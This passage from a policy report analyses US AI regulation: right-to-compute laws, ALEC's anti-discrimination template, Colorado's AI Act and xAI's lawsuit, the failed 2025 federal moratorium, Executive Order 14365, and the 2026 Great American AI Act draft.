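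### Who should have to prove what

American courts normally uphold an economic regulation if the government had a rational reason for it, so a business that objects has to prove its case. ALEC Action, ALEC's sister organisation, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that a right to compute "flips that burden onto the government". Officials would then have to concentrate on threats they can show evidence for.

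Requiring officials to justify restrictions on computing is useful because it counters their tendency to be too cautious. An official who allows a harmful technology gets the blame, while one who blocks a useful technology usually doesn't, because the people it would have helped never find out. Computers are also tools for speaking and learning, so it isn't strange to give them some of the protection that speech has. A city that banned its residents from running AI models at home should have to give a very good reason.

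Supporters deny that this amounts to leaving AI unregulated. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, says Montana's law "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and leaves enforcement against fraud, harassment and safety risks in place. This understates the law's scope. Its definition of government actions includes a "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice", so it also covers measures much milder than a ban, such as a test that a developer must pass before selling a product.

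Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* cites critics who warn that the laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and local governments can do about AI projects. The laws give hobbyists and large companies the same right, but few hobbyists can afford to sue under them, and few need to, since local governments rarely try to regulate home computers. A small county may also drop a defensible rule because it can't afford a lawsuit, as some towns did when the tobacco industry threatened to sue.

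The burden of proof also falls on the government, which knows less than the companies it regulates. A data-centre company knows how much water and power its building will use, and an AI developer knows what its own tests found. The government needs that information to prove a restriction necessary, but a rule requiring companies to disclose it could itself be a "condition" that the government has to justify. A court might decide that a duty to report doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer, which would solve much of the problem. Legislators could also settle it by stating in the law that disclosure requirements need only a reasonable purpose, but neither Montana's law nor ALEC's model includes such a provision.

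## Anti-discrimination templates and the fight over Colorado's AI Act

Unlike right-to-compute laws, which restrict governments, anti-discrimination templates regulate companies that make or use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by algorithms, and in 2026 it replaced that law before it took effect. One of the alternatives it rejected was nearly identical to an ALEC template.

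### Discrimination without intent

An employer might screen job applications with software trained on records of its past hires. If most of those hires were men, the software may learn to give higher scores to details that are more common on men's applications, such as an unbroken work history, even if it is not given applicants' sex. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women, the women's pass rate of 18% is 60% of the men's rate of 30%.

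American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and usually requires proof of intent. Disparate impact requires no such proof. In a hiring case, applicants first show that a practice excludes one group much more often than another. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the applicants can still win if a less harmful practice would have worked as well. Not every civil-rights law allows disparate impact claims, but they matter a great deal for software because the people who build and use it often don't know that it favours one group over another.

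It is less clear when applicants can sue the developer as well as the employer. Workday, whose template appears in several state bills, is a defendant in the best-known case. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a job seeker's claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent for the employers using its software.

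### Three templates

The strictest template is the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act. It requires both developers and deployers, the organisations that use a tool, to avoid discriminatory results, intended or not, and to have independent auditors evaluate the tool. People harmed by a violation can sue. Pham and colleagues found that a 2024 federal bill closely follows this template. They also found that three of the bill's definitions are circular. Circular definitions may need only a small clarification, but they can also create a loophole.

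The bill attributed to Workday relies mainly on impact assessments, in which companies examine their own tools for bias. These assessments are cheaper than outside audits and can catch honest mistakes, but they help a rejected applicant only if someone outside the company can see them and act on them.

ALEC's Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act creates no new duties. Employers, landlords and lenders comply by obeying existing civil-rights laws, and no audit or notice counts as compliance. Anyone who could sue a deployer before could still do so. The act's safe harbour does, however, change the position of developers.

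### How ALEC's safe harbour works

Under the safe harbour, a developer is liable only if it intends, directs or knowingly assists the discrimination. ALEC's text contains two versions. The one in the act's general rules limits liability "under this Act". The other is optional, for legislators who want to amend each civil-rights chapter of the state code separately, and limits liability "under this chapter".

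Suppose the rejected women sue the software's developer under the state's fair-employment chapter. If the legislature put the safe harbour into that chapter, their statistics are not enough, and they must show that the developer meant to discriminate or knowingly helped. They could still sue the employer without proving intent.

The women have a better case if the legislature enacted only the general version. They can argue that their claim arises under the employment chapter, not ALEC's act, which creates no liability of its own. The developer would reply that this reading gives the safe harbour no effect. It would also cite the legislature's wish, stated in the act's findings, to spare developers who "neither intend nor knowingly facilitate" discrimination. Courts dislike readings that make a clause pointless, so the developer might win anyway.

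Another clause keeps existing "burdens of proof, defenses, and remedies" unchanged. The women would argue that having to prove intent increases their burden, and the clause's heading, "Continuity of Legal Standards", supports them. But lawyers normally use "burden of proof" to mean who must prove something and how convincingly, not what they must prove. Courts also tend to prefer a specific rule to a general one. The continuity clause therefore probably preserves disparate-impact claims against deployers, but it only weakly protects the same claims against developers. Legislators who want to preserve both could add a sentence saying so.

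The chapter version is also broader than it needs to be. It covers any person who "designs, licenses, or distributes a technology" and doesn't require the lawsuit to be about that technology. Read literally, it would protect a software company from disparate-impact claims by its own job applicants, though a court would probably reject that reading. A bank that builds its own lending model has a stronger claim to protection because it designed the technology behind the decision, and it could end up better protected than a bank that bought the same model.

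Some protection for developers is reasonable. They often can't see how customers use a tool or whom the customers turn down, and a programmer who gives away document-sorting software should not be liable for every landlord who uses it to screen tenants. But if liability depends on what developers know, they have a reason to avoid learning about bias. A developer that finds its tool rejecting women more often and keeps selling it unchanged may be knowingly assisting discrimination, while a developer can avoid that liability by never testing the tool.

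### The same wording in a safety law

ALEC's act does not preempt frontier AI laws, so a state that adopted it could still pass one, as could a city with the necessary powers. Its safe harbour would protect the developer of a frontier model only against discrimination claims.

The wording would matter far more if drafters reused it for other harms. Suppose a state made developers liable only if they intended, directed or knowingly assisted "unlawful conduct" by their users, and a criminal then used a poorly safeguarded model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer did not intend the attack or know about it, so the hospital could not recover damages from the developer, even if the attack had been easy to prevent. The state could still require safety plans, but developers would have less reason to write good ones.

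ALEC's act also relies on the claim that existing law is enough. ALEC Action (2025) made this argument in a letter urging Virginia's governor to veto a bill similar to Colorado's law. It said that the state should use its consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws against "proven and specific harms", and that the bill's loose definitions would cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning. The governor vetoed the bill.

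The argument about definitions is strong, since a law meant for hiring tools should not regulate spreadsheets. The claim that existing law is enough has a practical weakness, because applicants can't sue over software they don't know about. Employers rarely mention an algorithm in rejection letters, and even an applicant who suspects one was involved can't compare results for men and women.

### Colorado's 2024 law and the ALEC alternative

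Colorado's SB24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, went well beyond existing law. Any company that developed or deployed a "high-risk" system had to take reasonable care to keep it from discriminating, and deployers also had to carry out impact assessments. A company could therefore break the law by failing to use reasonable care, even if no applicant had proved discrimination in court. When Polis signed the bill, he said it would need changes before it took effect in February 2026.

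MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) describes four competing bills in a special session that August. One would have delayed the law and limited it to employment and public safety. A bipartisan bill would mainly have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI. A Democratic bill would have dropped the duty of care but made developers and deployers jointly liable for many violations. Representative Brianna Titone supported it because developers "have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does", while Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican, called it "a business killer".

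The fourth bill came from Senator Mark Baisley, also a Republican. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) matches ALEC's template nearly word for word and would also have repealed SB24-205. According to MultiState, Baisley had submitted the bill to ALEC as a possible model, so the text may have gone from him to ALEC rather than the reverse.

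Baisley's bill used only the general version of the safe harbour, which limited liability "under this part 17" of the state's consumer-protection law. Colorado's main civil-rights statute is in a different title of the state code, so the safe harbour might have done little to stop lawsuits under that statute.

A Senate committee killed the bill by three votes to two on the first day of the session, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025) shows that Baisley tried again three days later with an amendment to replace the whole text of the Democratic bill with his own. Legislators could agree only to delay SB24-205 until June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

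### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It argued that SB24-205 was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated free speech and equal protection. On speech, it claimed that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument fits a chatbot's answers better than a score that ranks tenants, because courts have long treated refusing someone a home as conduct that states can regulate.

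The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026). Its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), argued that deployers who found disparities would feel pressure to adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. On this view, such a law pushes companies to make decisions based on race or sex.

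The diversity exemption was easier to challenge, because it openly treated some kinds of discrimination differently from others. The objection to disparate impact is much broader. A company can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for instance by removing a question that doesn't predict job performance. If courts nevertheless accepted the objection, it would threaten older disparate-impact laws that have nothing to do with AI. Supporters of ALEC's approach rely heavily on those laws when they say that existing law is enough.

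No judge has ruled on these arguments. The parties asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and on April 27 a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, calls the order the first win for the Justice Department's AI litigation task force. The order stopped enforcement, but Weiser had agreed to it, so it is not evidence that the law was unconstitutional.

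### The replacement law

Polis had proposed a narrower approach in March. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that his plan would have replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on May 14, mostly follows that approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill has sponsors from both parties, including Baisley.

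The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Developers must give deployers information about a tool's intended uses, known risks and limits, and the kinds of data used to train it. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If someone gets a bad result, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. That person can also correct wrong data and ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies with thousands of applicants may try to use this exception often.

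The new law no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. It relies instead on the state's existing civil-rights laws, much as Baisley's bill would have done, but gives people information that could help them use those laws. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defends the law by arguing that people who lose a job, a home or health care to an automated decision deserve to know the criteria.

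| | 2024 law | Baisley's 2025 bill | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Existing law only | Existing law only |
| New duties to share information | Yes | None | Yes |
| When a developer is liable | If it fails to use reasonable care | If it intends, directs or knowingly aids discrimination | If a deployer uses the tool as intended or marketed and unlawful discrimination results |

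The 2026 law limits developers' liability without requiring proof that they intended to discriminate. If an employer uses a hiring tool as its developer advertised and the tool unlawfully screens out women, the developer can be liable for its share of the fault. If the employer instead uses a shift-scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss, the developer isn't liable under this section. Developers control what they advertise, so this is a fairer limit than ALEC's, and it doesn't reward them for failing to test. The law also voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination, which stops a large software firm from passing its share to a small employer.

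People can still sue under the existing civil-rights laws, but only the attorney general can enforce the new information duties. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the work in the fiscal year ending in mid-2027, assuming it would need two-fifths of one employee's time.

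The law does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. xAI could probably keep Grok exempt by meeting these conditions. xAI also needs to rewrite its lawsuit, because the law no longer contains the duty of care that the company challenged.

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1 and scheduled a hearing on the draft for October 26 (Colorado Attorney General, 2026, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that does not bind it. The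 start date had not changed by November 20, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

Companies may get extra time anyway, because the April court order also covers any law that replaced SB24-205 in the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after the rules become final to ask for an injunction, and Weiser's office cannot act on violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days afterwards. If the office adopts the rules on January 1, xAI will have until January 29 to file. Companies will owe the new duties from January 1, but the state will probably be unable to penalise violations that occur in at least the first several weeks.

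## The failed ban on state AI laws in 2025 and the executive order that followed

While Colorado was arguing over its AI law in 2025, Congress considered suspending that law and most others like it. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump pursued the same goal without Congress by signing an executive order.

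### What the House ban covered

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the ban to resolve what he called a patchwork of state regulation. His committee approved it 30–24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports.

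The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced most of them. The bill set no federal safety rules for that period.

The proposed ban defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. An ordinary credit score fits that definition. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) listed rules the ban would have suspended, including bans on rent-setting algorithms and the parts of 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated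 profiling. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 affected laws, according to *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, defended the ban's broad definitions in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), a collection of eight experts' views. He argued that a vague definition is harmful in a law that imposes duties, because businesses must guess whether the law covers them. He thought vagueness mattered less in the ban, where the only question was whether a state law singled out AI.

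The ban would have applied to laws that regulate AI, whether or not they single it out. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that privacy and negligence law regulate AI just as a speed limit regulates trucks even though it applies to all vehicles. Such laws would therefore have stayed in force only if they fell under one of the ban's exceptions.

### The exceptions

The main exception had three conditions, joined by "and":

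1. The law's primary purpose and effect is to help people deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or simplifying permits.
2. The law places no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation or liability rule, unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with "comparable functions".
3. Any fee is reasonable, reflects costs, and treats AI like other systems that do comparable things.

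A separate exception preserved any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

The second condition made the ban a regulatory parity clause. A state law requiring every insurer to give reasons when it denies a claim would meet the condition, because an insurer that uses AI would owe the same explanation as one that uses a simple checklist program. A law requiring reasons only when AI made the decision would not meet it.

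The bill required the comparator to be a "model" or "system" that was neither AI nor an automated decision system. That left few options and ruled out most software that scores people. It's unclear whether a human claims adjuster would have counted as a system.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports noted that some functions, such as realistic deepfakes and facial recognition, exist only because of AI. A court could have decided that a rule about them failed because nothing comparable existed without AI, or it could have described the function broadly enough to find something comparable. For example, a self-driving taxi has no close equivalent in ordinary software, but an ordinary taxi also takes passengers where they want to go. The Maryland tax agency faced the same choice when deciding whether digital and print advertising were similar.

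Frontier AI laws aren't generally applicable, so they would have failed before a court reached the comparator. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) expects courts to rule that California's frontier AI law isn't generally applicable. He considers it unsettled whether the term covers laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from imitation by any technology but which legislators passed because of AI.

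The word "and" caused a bigger problem. Venzke argued that a law had to meet all three conditions, and hardly any civil-rights or consumer law has the primary purpose of helping people deploy AI. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* instead treated the conditions as separate ways to qualify. The drafters probably meant this, since the comparable-functions test would have saved almost nothing on Venzke's reading. But courts start with the text, and the House kept the "and" when it revised other parts of the ban.

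Later lawsuits show why that word mattered. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. If the ban had passed, OpenAI could have argued that those laws regulate AI and that promoting it is not their primary purpose.

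The exception for criminal laws would have had odd results. As Cantwell noted, a state could have prosecuted someone for spreading sexual deepfakes, but the victim could not have sued under a state deepfake law. A legislature could have kept a duty to publish safety plans by replacing the fine for violations with a harsher criminal penalty.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

The Senate can pass a budget reconciliation bill by simple majority, but its Byrd Rule restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, as Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws therefore had to connect it to federal money.

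On June 5, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed adding $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme and requiring states to pause their AI rules to qualify, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, approved a version that called the ban a "temporary pause".

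Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee said the pause was voluntary and applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. The committee also said in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that participating states could keep their technology-neutral laws.

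Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the revised text put the whole $42.45 billion programme at risk. The federal government had promised Utah $317 million, for example, but Utah had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build its networks. Under that text, the state could not do so until it certified that it had paused its AI laws. The federal government could also cancel the original award and offer the money again with the AI condition attached.

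The wording partly supported Cantwell, because the restriction covered funds spent "under this section", and that section was the entire BEAD statute. If Cruz wanted to reach only the new money, he could have named that sum. Few governors would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars to test which reading was correct.

On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise. They cut the pause to five years and added examples of laws that states could enforce, including laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. To be exempt, however, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because nearly all its burden falls on AI companies, even though the senators had written the exemption with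 that act in mind.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* answered that the deal only named some of the general laws that the pause already exempted. That is true of the list, but the burden test was new. Because of the word "or", a state would have lost if its law fell mainly on AI, even if the state had a good reason. A test that barred only undue burdens would have let the state defend its law by giving that reason.

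### The 99–1 vote and the defence bill

Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, the Senate adopted an amendment she and Cantwell had proposed to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

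The vote overstates opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself urged senators to remove it after the deal collapsed. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) opposes preemption but attributes the ban's defeat to poor drafting and the budget rules rather than to near-unanimous support for state AI laws.

In November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, and Trump publicly backed the idea. A defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters would have needed some Democratic votes. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

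### What the executive order could do without Congress

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until one exists. The order's effect depends on the powers those agencies already have.

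| Instruction | What it could achieve without a new statute | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Court rulings against laws that already violate the Constitution or federal law | The department had joined one suit and supported another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Guidance for lawsuits and funding decisions | Missed its March deadline |
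| Conditions on broadband money and other grants | Pressure on states, where grant statutes allow such conditions | No sign by June of money withheld |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models | Preemption only if Congress has given the FCC authority over AI | The FCC chairman had said it would open one |
| FTC policy statement on state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | The agency's view of existing law | The FTC sought comments on it in July |
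| Recommendation for a federal law | None unless Congress acts | The White House published a framework in March, but Congress had not enacted it |

The task force's usefulness depends on how many state laws are already unlawful. The order suggests arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of those pigs live in other states. A state AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would be hard to defeat on this ground alone.

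The Justice Department first backed xAI by joining its suit against Colorado. In August 2026 it also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports, and the Minnesota ban arguably protects both. The order itself exempts child-safety laws, along with laws on data centres and on a state's own use of AI, only from the recommendation to Congress, so these exemptions do not limit the task force.

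The order's broadband condition is narrower than the one in Cruz's bill. It applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the money the administration saved by making the BEAD programme cheaper. Because agencies need authority from Congress to attach conditions to grants, the order limits the condition to what federal law allows. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

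A threat to cut funding can influence legislators before anyone carries it out. Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah.

Under the order, agencies must also consider requiring states that receive other grants to promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Such agreements would resemble the House ban, but each would cover only one state and one grant.

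The delays weakened the order. The FCC's deadline for starting its proceeding runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list. The FTC asked for comments about four months after its final statement was due. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that an administration proposal from around the same time specifically mentioned Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed.

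Most states kept pursuing AI laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, including many from Republicans. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill almost unanimously. Asked about Trump's threat, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent."

### The case for one national rule

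Some opponents of the House ban agree that the country needs national rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said it was "not wise" for 50 states to have hundreds of different AI regulations, according to IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025).

The most common argument for preemption is the cost of compliance. A ten-person company selling a hiring tool nationwide must read each state's law, pay for legal advice and perhaps maintain several versions of its product. A large company faces similar costs but can spread them over far more sales. Alvarez accepts that small firms' worries may be partly justified, though she expects large companies to gain at least as much from preemption.

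The usual counts of bills and laws exaggerate this burden. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which uses data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. But MultiState says that most state AI laws either do things like set up study committees or place no duties on AI developers or deployers. Brookman adds that many of the rest cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes or self-driving cars, so a given developer may not have to follow any of them.

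A different worry is that a large state ends up governing everyone. If a developer trains one model for the whole country and changes it to satisfy California, people in Ohio are affected by a rule that none of their elected representatives voted for. This objection is serious, but a developer that follows California's rule everywhere does not face fifty different rules. The patchwork argument is stronger for products that companies can adapt to each state, such as hiring tools, than for frontier models, where the large-state argument applies better.

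Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity told Congress that regulatory fragmentation threatens national security, and asked it to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it develops a national framework. A single set of rules would save engineers time on duplicate paperwork, which matters in a close race, but a strict federal law could slow American companies as much as a strict state law. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument for rules that are easy to comply with than for national rules.

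Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that a moratorium is a familiar way to protect a young industry. The best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but Alvarez says it differs from the House ban because it dealt with one well-defined subject, taxation. The House ban covered almost every kind of regulation.

### The $600 billion estimate

The trade association CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

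The first is $39 billion saved through cheaper contracts. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive. CCIA assumes that preemption would increase AI use among professional-services contractors by 20%, and multiplies the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain. It then takes 3% of the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on these contractors over ten years, which also assumes that they would pass all of their savings on to the government.

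The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. It assumes the government will collect its usual 17.3% of that output in taxes, which gives $114 billion in 2035, and adds the smaller amounts for earlier years.

The tax calculation has a basic error. CCIA credits preemption with the entire 1.5% that AI is estimated to add to the economy, which implies that AI would add nothing before 2036 if states kept their laws. In its own text, CCIA claims only that most of the domestic benefits would come later without preemption.

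Suppose that without preemption AI raises output by 1.5%, Penn Wharton's estimate, and that preemption makes this effect 20% larger, the increase CCIA assumes for contractors' use of AI. The table shows the results if preemption makes the effect 20% or 5% larger.

| Effect of preemption | Cheaper contracts | Extra tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As CCIA published it | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
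| AI use and its economic effect rise by 20% | $39 billion | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| AI use and its economic effect rise by 5% | $10 billion | $28 billion | $38 billion |

CCIA gives no evidence for the 20%, so even the lower totals are guesses. They also leave out any harm that state laws would have prevented.

Six months earlier, the same economist had put the savings at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The later estimate is more than twice as high because he used a different forecast of AI's economic effect, though he still assumed a 20% increase in AI use. Preemption may well save money, but neither estimate is a good guide to how much.

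### Objections from states and safety groups

Lieu supported preemption in principle but opposed "preempting with nothing". Fortune (2025) reports a similar complaint from Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose frontier AI bill the governor vetoed in 2024. He said Congress was quite capable of "failing to act while also banning states from acting".

Both Republicans and Democrats opposed the ban. Forty attorneys general were against it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025). In addition, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter opposing it. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the Senate's vote to remove the ban with the words "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium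 from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

Safety and consumer groups objected to the ban's length as well as its breadth. Alvarez points out that large language models did not exist ten years earlier, so legislators could hardly know which state powers they would need by 2035. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that preemption would be a "massive blow" to laws protecting children, workers and privacy, according to S&P Global (2025).

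Alvarez also argues that the ban was unconstitutional because it interfered with powers that belong to the states. This argument is more convincing for laws on how a state runs its own courts and agencies than for laws on private companies, because Congress can generally free companies from state regulation of interstate business. The ban had no exception for rules on how judges or officials use AI.

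She blames companies for the patchwork because they opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state laws. That is only partly fair, because California's leaders also helped stop the 2022 bill.

Some state officials support a national AI law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In late 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures had opposed any attempt to override state AI laws, "whether through executive action or legislation".

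## The Great American AI Act and the federal bills of 2026

In 2025, Congress considered banning state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. In June 2026, two House members proposed federal safety duties for developers of the most capable models in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of how anyone develops an AI model. By December, the main federal bills on frontier AI still included safety duties but let states go beyond them.

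### From the White House framework to a bipartisan draft

In its seven-pillar legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. The framework's effect depended on someone writing a bill that could pass.

TechFreedom, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, argues that preemption needs a bipartisan compromise. Ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which supports that view.

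*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. On June 4 they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed its release.

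### What developers would owe

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. If they had more than $500 million, the company is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations.

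Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the main duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time of its release, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon die or be seriously hurt. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, they would have to hire a federally licensed auditor. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

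Much of this copies the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal draft would go further by making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now part of the standards institute NIST, a separate regulator with $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules.

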